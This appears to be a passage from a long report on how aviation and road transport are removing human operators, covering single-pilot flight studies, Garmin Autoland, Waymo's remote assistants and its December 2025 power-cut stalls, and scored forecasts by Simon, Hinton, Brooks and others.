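A pilot who was alone during a medical emergency chose an unsuitable airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake after the other pilot came back. One case cannot show how often such errors happen, but a second pilot is there to catch them. Software could check some predictable tasks, though not every decision.

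Toilet breaks were also a problem. The lone pilot had to stay strapped in for 150 minutes, which is longer than healthy pilots go between visits on average (a little over two hours).

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They also expected little economic benefit unless regulators let crews work longer hours, and they saw no sign that regulators would. Without that change, airlines would pay for new equipment and training and get little in return.

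Flying a whole flight with one pilot requires much more from the aircraft. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from the 1980s. On charter and similar flights, 32 incapacitations of lone pilots led to 32 deaths. On scheduled airlines, the other pilot landed safely after all 51 recorded incapacitations. Accident records probably miss lone pilots who recovered in time, so the first figure overstates the danger, but the second is strong evidence that a second pilot can take over safely.

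If the only pilot collapses during take-off, the aircraft must detect this almost at once, then either stop or climb away, choose an airport and land. It must therefore be able to fly almost entirely by itself before it can safely carry just one pilot, so a single-pilot aircraft needs nearly the same technology as one with no pilot. The single-pilot stage could be short, or it could last for decades because passengers and regulators want somebody aboard to make decisions.

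A ground operator could replace the second pilot instead. If that person assists only one flight, the airline saves nothing and adds a radio link that may fail. If the operator covers several flights, the airline saves money, but two flights may need help at once.

### "Not demonstrated" and "unsafe"

The study did not show that flying with one pilot in cruise is unsafe. Rutten and colleagues did not estimate the accident rate of such flights, and manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. EASA says the result applies to current cockpits, "within the limits of the research".

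A study of this size also could not have proved equal safety by counting accidents. Suppose two-pilot flights have one fatal accident per 10 million. To be 95% confident that single-pilot flights are no worse, an airline would need about 30 million of them without a fatal accident, because (1 − 1/10,000,000)^30,000,000 is about 5%. Regulators instead have to judge whether each thing the second pilot does has an adequate replacement. By that test, some of the findings are evidence against today's equipment, especially the lack of a monitor as good as a colleague, though better equipment could change that.

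A forecaster should read the result as a delay of unknown length. EASA now wants manufacturers to prove a "smart cockpit" in ordinary two-pilot service before it considers smaller crews. Dubois called the report a change of heart in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, while EASA says it always expected cockpits to need changes. The 1981 task force could use an existing record of two-pilot flying, but no equivalent exists for smaller crews. The nearest is "controlled rest", which already lets European pilots nap for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies.

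### What unions and manufacturers want

Manufacturers argue that modern cockpits are automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise. A 2022 Airbus presentation, which Rutten and colleagues summarise, set goals such as detecting drowsiness, reducing workload and allowing a safe toilet break. Airbus's research also extends beyond cruise, and in 2020 the company demonstrated automatic take-offs guided by cameras.

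Unions oppose both ideas. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper from the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), argues that the motive is money and that automation should help two pilots instead of replacing one. It adds that junior pilots learn by flying alongside experienced ones. The paper quotes EASA's study accurately but goes further than the study did by calling the risks "beyond tolerable levels". The federations have an interest in protecting jobs, just as manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft, but their point about training would hold even if the new equipment worked perfectly.

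Cabin crew, ground staff, controllers and engineers joined the pilots' campaign in December 2026, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. An airline that wants smaller crews may now face opposition from most of its workforce.

EASA is writing rules for AI in aviation, and its first proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a June concept paper also considers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA also still has a rulemaking task on flying with one pilot in cruise, provided that it is equally safe.

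In the United States, some aircraft went back from one pilot to two. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that in September the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew exemptions that let trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citation jets alone, after finding widespread failure to follow the training conditions. By October, the agency was open to finding a way to restore these flights, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026). The aircraft were as capable as before, so a forecaster should not treat the removal of a pilot as permanent just because the technology works.

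### Emergency autoland

Small aircraft often have only one pilot, and their passengers usually cannot fly the plane. Garmin's Autoland, certified in May 2020, takes over if the pilot stops responding, the cabin loses pressure or someone presses a button. It picks an airport, flies there, broadcasts its intentions, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It uses satellite positioning and does not need an instrument landing system at the runway.

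Garmin Autoland's first real use came on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado, and the system engaged automatically. It broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed, so they left the system on and watched it, ready to take over. The aircraft landed safely at an airport near Denver.

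By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Garmin Autoland, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one real activation. One success in one attempt is consistent at the 95% level with a true success rate as low as 5%, so test flights provide much more evidence than that activation does. Regulators are nonetheless approving the system for more aircraft, including the Pilatus PC-12 Pro (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

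Emergency autoland gives a small aircraft something close to a safe stop, but it depends on other people. One of the King Air's broadcasts gave 19 minutes to landing, during which controllers had to keep other aircraft out of its way. They then closed the airport for a time. This disruption is acceptable in a rare emergency but would be unworkable for routine landings. The system also does not decide whether to take off or how to avoid a storm on an ordinary flight. It could make flying with one pilot much safer without making pilotless flight much more likely soon. It may also help pilots keep flying alone, because it addresses the strongest objection to single-pilot flight.

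### Drones with remote crews

Large military drones have flown without anyone aboard for decades. The American MQ-9 Reaper typically has a pilot and a sensor operator in a ground station, often thousands of miles away. For much of its history, a separate crew near the runway handled take-off and landing, because a satellite link delays commands by a second or more. These people are still operators, and when they steer the aircraft directly, their work is equivalent to remote driving.

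Air forces moved the crew to the ground to keep them out of danger and to let them change shifts during very long flights. Neither benefit requires fewer people. A Reaper with two operators on duty has a staffing ratio of 2, compared with 1 for a single-seat fighter. Some small delivery drones have a much lower ratio, with one person supervising many aircraft. These drones have nobody aboard who could be hurt if they come down in an emergency, so they are a poor guide to when airliners will lose their pilots.

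## Self-driving cars

Some cars already operate without drivers, partly because a car in trouble can usually pull over within a minute, while an airliner has to reach a runway. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. The service was available in 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Nearly all other cars in those cities still have drivers.

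SAE International's levels divide the work between car and person as follows.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, warns or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives and makes a safe stop within its operating domain | Rides |
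| 5 | The same, anywhere a person could drive | Rides |

Waymo's cars are Level 4, and no car in service is Level 5. The millions of Level 2 cars on the road still have human operators.

### How Waymo removed its drivers

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 with trained employees behind the wheel. It mapped streets in detail and, in 2017, began testing cars with an empty driver's seat in the Phoenix suburbs, where roads are wide and it seldom rains. The public service that followed in 2020 was much smaller than carmakers had predicted for that time.

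Waymo repeats the same sequence in each new city. In July 2026, it was about to take the specialists out of its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with only employees riding at first. It usually admits people on a waiting list next, then everyone. In Dallas and Houston, the last step took about six months. Waymo adds freeways later still, after separate driverless tests. A new model of car also starts with a specialist aboard, even though Waymo has run other models without drivers for years. Waymo has therefore removed the driver many times, once for each combination of place, road type and vehicle.

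A self-driving car company removes drivers faster in later cities because it can copy its software to each one, whereas a metro company has to fit platform doors in every station.

Waymo's ridership grew very fast from a small base for two years, but that growth was a poor guide to the following year. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, which calculated that the same growth would bring a million rides a week by early 2026. The actual figure in February 2026 was just over 400,000. By June it was over 500,000, with a fleet of 3,500 vehicles, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026).

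The most detailed recent figures are for California, where Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That is 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April. Between April and September, Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, so an operating domain can shrink as well as grow. In October the company opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Lambert (2026) describes further expansion in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

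At the February rate of 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would cover about 208 million miles a year, less than 0.01% of the more than 3 trillion that Americans drive. Counted from 2020, the removal lag for American cars is at least six years and far from over. A forecaster who counts only Waymo's passenger fleet would find that most of the cars already run unattended, but Waymo built that fleet to run without drivers.

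### Cruise, Tesla and the Chinese companies

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was also running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which was meant to be the safe way to stop, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting how safe its cars were. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

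The reference class should include Cruise as well as Waymo, for the same reason that a forecast for a curriculum project should include the teams that never finished. A forecaster who looks only at Waymo will overestimate how often companies that remove their drivers manage to keep them out.

Waymo started with small areas where its cars needed no driver and expanded them, whereas Tesla sells a Level 2 system that owners can use on most roads and hopes to improve it until it needs no supervision. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. In California, the regulator still described Tesla's cars as having drivers in its January 2026 questions to the industry. If Tesla's approach works, it could remove the driver across a large area very quickly, because millions of its cars are already on the road. Forecasters can't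 tell from those cars when that will happen, because people still supervise them.

Chinese companies have followed a route closer to Waymo's. According to ChoZan's *China's Robotaxi Market*, Baidu's Apollo Go gave 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, or nearly 250,000 a week, compared with over 400,000 a week for Waymo at the time. Pony.ai had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June and wants more than 3,500 by the end of the year. Lee reports in *Robotaxi revenue surges fivefold* that each car makes a profit in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, although the company's total losses are still growing. WeRide began charging for driverless rides in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. The removal of human operators is therefore not limited to one company or to American regulators.

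### Crash rates

The best peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is by Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo has since applied the same method to 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026, and reports these results in crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.91 | 0.71 | −82% |
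| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.68 | 0.30 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.23 | 0.01 | −94% |

An update covering 270 million miles, through June, shows almost the same reductions. The figures include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. This probably helps explain why injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. A carefully driven car can more easily avoid a driver who runs a red light than one about to hit it from behind.

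The human figures come from police reports in the same counties, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The researchers also assume that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 3.91 × 0.68 = 2.66 and the reduction would be 73% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

Other limits matter more for a forecaster. The human figures leave out freeways and cannot be matched to the times of day when Waymo drives, although crashes are more common late at night. The figures also cover all drivers, including drunk ones, so they do not show how Waymo compares with a sober professional. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 50 over the same distance. With only three events, the true reduction could be between about 82% and 99%. Deaths are rarer still, so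 proving a lower death rate takes far more driving.

Insurance records are a useful check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains little of the gap.

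Waymo took part in both studies, but it has to report its crashes to the federal regulator, and anyone can download the data. There is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people in the places where they drive. However, those cars have support from remote assistants, and nobody has measured their crash rate without that help.

### What remote assistants do

In early 2026, seven companies answered Senator Markey's questions about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said that its staff can only advise, and that a truck will pull off the road by itself if they don't answer its request. The others described similar arrangements, with one major exception.

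| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they drive? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Zoox | Give information, or suggest or approve a path | No |
| Waymo | The same; a special team can also prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | No, by the company's account |
| Tesla | The same, and also change the car's path or move it a short distance | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

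Most of Waymo's requests are small. An assistant might check whether a car is clean or draw a path around an obstacle, usually within a few seconds, and then take the next request from any car in the fleet. The car keeps driving while it waits, if it can, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. It can also reject the advice. As of February 2026, staff had used the 2 mph tool only in training.

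About 70 assistants were on duty for 3,000 vehicles that month, or one for every 43. Waymo gives both numbers in its letter, though it calls its staffing ratio confidential. Each assistant covered somewhat fewer than 43 moving cars, because some of the 3,000 are always charging or parked. But the 70 do not include the people who fetch stuck cars, clean the fleet or talk to passengers.

Other published ratios of remote operators to cars are higher. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs. Pony.ai had reached one operator per 20 cars by early 2025 and aimed for one per 30 by the end of the year. A required ratio shows what the regulator will accept, and the cars may need fewer operators than that.

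All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often staff step in, but California's data now cover some of these cases. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 in which Waymo's remote team helped a car, about one every 200 miles. That is 73 an hour, which would keep fewer than four people busy if each stop took three minutes of their time. Either these stops are a small part of the assistants' work, or Waymo keeps most of its staff in reserve for busy periods. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, whereas Waymo had told Markey that requests per mile were falling. Both can be true because most requests do not lead to a stop.

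The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also found that Waymo was the only company using remote assistants abroad. About half of its assistants were in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The one-way delay for messages from there is about 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 within the United States. Markey treats the longer delay as a safety risk. It would be one if the assistants were steering, but an extra tenth of a second matters little when a person takes several seconds to answer.

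Markey also reports a more worrying finding by federal investigators, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. All seven companies had assured him that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A remote assistant can therefore make a car less safe, though we can't tell from one failure how often this happens.

### Has the driver gone or moved?

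Waymo maintains that its cars no longer have human drivers. Nobody watches the cars continuously, and nobody can drive them remotely. Miller (2026) thinks people should talk about remote help as a normal partnership between humans and machines, not as an embarrassing secret. Markey's report, by contrast, argues that if staff step in often, the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention", no matter who is technically driving.

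Waymo is right that its remote assistants do not do the ordinary driving, since they do not watch the cars and one person could not drive 43 of them. Tesla's remote staff are closer to being operators during the short periods when they take control. But office staff now do other parts of a driver's job, including judging whether an odd situation is safe and dealing with the police after a crash. The driver has mostly gone for the purpose of forecasting jobs, since far fewer people do the work. What the cars do when nobody answers matters more for forecasting whether a fleet can manage without people.

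### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

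Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that some signals had failed by noon and that its cars coped well for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day in most of the city.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, since congestion can also hold a car for two minutes. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. The authority also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

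Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars did rather well when measured per signal, but the city was more concerned with where some of them stopped. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a crew on its way to a fire.

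Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city believes it undercounted the problems because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

A way of stopping that is safe for one machine may be unsafe when a whole fleet does it. A self-driving car that waits at an intersection with its hazard lights on keeps its passenger reasonably safe, but if many cars do this on streets that ambulances need, they endanger other people.

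### Why a shared pool fails

A pool of assistants can be small because cars normally need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars share ten assistants, each request takes one minute, and each car drives for two hours between requests. On average, fewer than seven assistants are busy and a car waits only a few seconds.

Now the lights fail, and each car needs confirmation after every six minutes of driving. Ten assistants can answer ten requests a minute, so it takes them 80 minutes to get round all 800 cars. The wait is

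cars ÷ answers per minute − minutes driving − minutes being helped = 800 ÷ 10 − 6 − 1 = 73 minutes

At any moment, more than 700 of the 800 cars are standing still, although none has broken down. Doubling the staff to 20 would still leave a wait of 33 minutes. Removing the queue would take about 114 assistants, who would have almost nothing to do on a normal day.

These numbers are invented, and San Francisco's cars did much better, but the mechanism matches what Waymo described. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, when the fleet was small enough for people to answer them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that mobile networks failed too. That may have added to the delays, but requests could only pile up at Waymo's end if most of them were getting through.

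A single cause can also overload several kinds of staff at once. The same surge delayed answers on the hotline the city was using to get cars moved, and crews sent to collect cars have to drive through the same traffic. In Beijing in September 2025, a hailstorm sent many of Pony.ai's cars to the side of the road together. They stopped where they should have, but one remote worker then spent several hours checking cars and calling passengers, according to KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*.

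Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request help. In Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a manager tells the city that Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, so cars there no longer need to request help at dark traffic lights. In the example above, if cars needed confirmation at only one in twenty of the places where they had been requesting it, they would again drive for two hours between requests, and ten assistants would be enough. Zoox puts fewer cars on the road when its remote staff are overloaded. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet.

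Neither remedy shows that one person per 43 cars is enough in every emergency. Waymo's new setting covers power cuts because the company has already experienced one. An earthquake could block roads, start fires and cut communications at the same time, and cars would need help with many things besides dark traffic lights. The regulator still let the service keep growing, and in August 2026 it approved a much larger area that includes Sacramento and San Diego.

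## How past automation forecasts turned out

Driverless taxis reached the public later and on a much smaller scale than carmakers had promised, but about eight years earlier than the roboticist Rodney Brooks had thought possible. Brooks disputes that he was wrong, because remote staff still help the taxis. Any comparison of forecasters' accuracy therefore has to start by establishing what each person was forecasting.

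### How to score a forecast

A score needs an event, the date someone forecast for it and the date it happened. The signed error is

error = year it happened − year forecast

The error is positive if a machine arrives later than forecast and negative if it arrives earlier. If a machine forecast for 2021 arrives in 2026, the error is +5 years. If it still has not arrived in 2026, the error is at least +5 years, just as an operator who is still in place gives only a minimum lag.

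A five-year error is more serious in a five-year forecast than in a thirty-year one. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, allows for this by counting a forecast as correct if the event falls within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 that an event would happen in 2000 is correct if it happens between 1997 and 2003.

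A forecast's wording of the event often matters more than its date. Mullins gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

Famous failures are a poor sample for judging how optimistic forecasters are. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 failed forecasts by 30 people, and only two of the forecasts were too pessimistic. The list leaves out every forecast that came true, so it would look the same whether these people had made 50 forecasts or 5,000. It also includes only forecasts whose deadline has passed, so it would omit a 2018 forecast that a machine would not arrive until 2040, even if the machine arrived in 2025.

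Muehlhauser, who read many early AI forecasts in their original context, concluded in 2016 that people commonly exaggerate the hype of the 1950s and 1960s. In a 1973 survey of British and American computer scientists, almost all respondents correctly expected human-level machines to take more than twenty years, but people rarely quote their forecasts.

With that warning, here are some of the best-known forecasts about machines replacing people, along with two less famous ones that came close.

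| Forecast | Made | Forecast date | What had happened by late 2026 | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon: machines can do any human work | 1965 | 1985 | Not yet | At least +41 |
| General Motors: mass-produced cars with no steering wheel | About 2017 | 2019 | Not yet | At least +7 |
| Ford: the same | 2016 | 2021 | Not yet | At least +5 |
| Lyft: most rides in driverless cars | 2016 | 2021 | Not yet | At least +5 |
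| Elon Musk: a million Tesla robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Not yet | At least +6 |
| Geoffrey Hinton: AI reads scans better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021, perhaps 2026 | AI helps radiologists find more cancers | Unsettled |
| Levy and Murnane: computers will struggle to drive in traffic | 2004 | None | Driverless taxis since 2020 | Too late, but no date to score |
| Brooks: door-to-door driverless taxis | 2018 | 2032 or later | In San Francisco by 2024, with remote assistance | At least −8, or still open |
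| UITP: 2,200 km of unattended metro | Mid-2010s | 2025 | Passed by the end of 2023 | About −2 |
| Brad Templeton: robotaxis in London | 2013 | June 2026 | Paid rides since September, with drivers | +0.2, or still open |

### Simon, the carmakers and Hinton

Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, had helped write some of the first programs that could prove theorems and solve puzzles. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he forecast that machines would become capable of the rest of human work too. The forecast was about capability, so slow adoption doesn't explain why it was wrong. His mistake was to generalize from theorems and puzzles, which are a very narrow sample of the work people do.

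The carmakers' forecasts came half a century later. The news site techyes lists several, including the GM, Ford and Lyft dates in the table and Baidu's 2015 promise to sell self-driving cars to Chinese customers by 2020. GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in 2024, so its forecast may never come true. Musk's million robotaxis were due a year after he announced them. Six years after that deadline, CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) still classed the system in customers' Teslas as a form of Level 2, which means somebody has to watch the road.

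*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) revisits 20 forecasts about self-driving cars by senior executives, which Brooks dates to 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. These misses are closer to one large mistake than to eighteen separate ones, because the executives were all betting on the same technology and could read each other's announcements. The probability of missing all 18 was therefore higher than the 1 in 2¹⁸, or about 1 in 260,000, that would apply if each forecast independently had an even chance of being early or late.

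Executives have an incentive to name early dates because these attract investors, engineers and headlines. Brooks also thinks many people confuse the speed of research with the speed of large-scale deployment. A car that drives itself around a test route shows that the research is going well, but we can infer little from it about how long a company will need to make the car safe on every street of a city.

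Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. His statement combined a forecast about capability with advice that only makes sense if hospitals will soon need fewer radiologists.

The advice was bad. Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, found that American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places in 2025, which suggests that Mayo did not simply grow at the expense of other employers.

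The forecast about capability is harder to score. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this could be due to chance.

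In that trial, the AI sorted scans by risk, and for most women one radiologist then read the scan instead of two. Earlier results showed that this cut reading work by 44%, to an average of just over one reading per woman, but a radiologist still looked at every scan. The trial did not test AI on its own, so it cannot show whether Hinton was right that AI would be better than radiologists. He seems to have gone wrong by treating reading images as the whole job and assuming that demand for scans would stay the same.

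### Levy and Murnane on the left turn

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane erred in the other direction. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), they used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of what computers would find hard, because it is hard to imagine writing down all the rules a driver follows. In 2007, six driverless cars finished a race that DARPA, the American military research agency, held among other traffic in a mock town. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020.

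Levy and Murnane were probably right that nobody could write down the rules a driver follows, but a machine did not need those rules to drive. Engineers gave it laser scanners and detailed maps, and later software that learned from examples. Showing that a machine cannot do a job the way a person does is weak evidence that it cannot do the job some other way.

Levy and Murnane's example was still a fairly good guide to employment, though. Someone who read the book in 2004 and became a truck driver could have worked for two decades without much competition from computers. Because Levy and Murnane gave no date, critics and defenders can disagree about whether the first driverless taxi proved them wrong or whether that would require most trucks to have no driver.

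### Two forecasts that came close

In the mid-2010s, the public transport association UITP forecast about 2,200 km of unattended metro by 2025. UITP's count had passed that by the end of 2023, so the forecast date was about two years too late. That error is well under 30% of the time between the forecast and 2025.

Extending the past trend would have been less accurate than UITP's forecast. According to International Railway Journal, UITP said that growth had doubled in each earlier decade and was "set to quadruple" in the next. UITP was presumably counting lines already planned or under construction. This is a sound method because metros take many years to open and cities seldom abandon one halfway. Adding up many lines also helps, since a delay in one city can offset an early opening or an unexpected project in another. The forecast therefore succeeded mostly because of its method, which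 only works where builders must commit years in advance.

At an event in London in 2013, Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had advised Google's self-driving car project, said that robotaxis would arrive in the city on 22 June 2026. He recalls in *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026) that he gave the date as a joke, but based it on his real predictions. He calls it "impossibly spot on" because three companies were waiting for regulators as the day approached.

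The forecast was not quite that accurate. Uber and the British company Wayve began paid rides on 3 September, 73 days after Templeton's date, with a licensed driver in every car (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Wayve (2026) describes the rides as "supervised". In October, the roughly two dozen cars being tested in London still had safety drivers (Wolmar, 2026, *London is the big test for driverless cars*). Wolmar had overtaken one stuck in the middle of a one-way street because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way.

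Popa says the driver is there because the law requires one. Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which must have a driver who is responsible for the journey. But a permit scheme for driverless services had been open since 15 May, and no company had completed its first stage in London. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, also blames technical problems, infighting at Transport for London and a power struggle in City Hall.

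The 30% rule gives a forecast made nearly 13 years ahead a margin of almost four years, so Templeton will still be right if driverless rides begin before about the spring of 2030. He deserves some credit for choosing a date well after 2020, the year by which many carmakers would soon promise driverless cars, but the exact day was luck. Many people have named dates for robotaxis, and at least one was likely to be close, so a single good forecast is weak evidence of skill.

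### Brooks and the remote assistants

Brooks published *My Dated Predictions* on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed its forecasts every year since. He had noticed that people underestimate how long adoption takes after a successful demonstration. Most of his forecasts take the form "no earlier than" a given year. One was that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area, before 2032.

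In January 2025, Brooks acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He still put it in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take longer but are not what people had promised.

Brooks's main argument is that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that needed no human input, either on board or remote. Waymo's remote staff give its cars high-level commands, by his estimate every few miles, and gig workers go out to close doors that passengers leave open. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks contrasts this with his own company's warehouse robots, which work without any remote operations staff. His concern is partly economic, because the point of removing the driver was to stop paying for one, and a company that pays for remote help loses some of that saving.

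Brooks's critics think he has changed the criteria for judging his predictions. In a Hacker News discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one commenter found his criteria so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet them. The commenter had heard that people intervene only once every 100 miles or more, and suspected that Brooks would not concede even at 1,000. Another wanted forecasters to put their predictions on an independent platform, where someone else decides which came true.

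The critics are mostly right, because Waymo's assistants answer requests instead of watching the cars. By their standard, Brooks missed by at least eight years, and the 30% rule allows only about four for a 14-year forecast. If remote assistants count as operators, the forecast is still open and may well prove correct.

Brooks's stronger objection, which gets less attention, is that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. His original wording specified "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points but did not mention remote staff, so he can claim to be partly right about the locations without redefining his terms.

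Brooks applied a different standard to another forecast, that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He agreed to count services with remote assistance, and said he would still be right because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. The argument is fair, since counting these services makes his forecast harder to meet. But Waymo already had 14 cities in September 2026, so it would need to grow about three and a half times, not five. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

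Some of Brooks's other forecasts are easier to score. He said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. But a "no earlier than" forecast can only fail if progress is fast, so "no earlier than 2100" would have done just as well for electric cars. The forecasts for which Brooks also gave a latest date are a better test, and some of those have been too optimistic. He expected regular tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, but the only two companies offering them have both paused their flights.

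Brooks could have avoided most of the argument about taxis by writing down in 2018 how much remote help he would allow, for instance one person on duty per 20 cars.

### Studies that score many forecasts

Researchers have also scored large sets of forecasts, which avoids relying on the famous ones. The oldest set is a list of 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 and thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts judge the list, and they found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived by then. Accuracy was about 80% for computers and communications and below 50% for all other fields. Albright suggests that computers were easier to forecast because their costs were already falling steadily in 1967. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the exercise for Open Philanthropy,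 thought the method sound enough that he saw little value in repeating it.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored about 300 forecasts with the 30% rule. Events were as likely to come later than forecast as earlier. The researchers found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why. Experts' forecasts were the most accurate about whether something would happen, and forecasts from quantitative methods were the most accurate about when.

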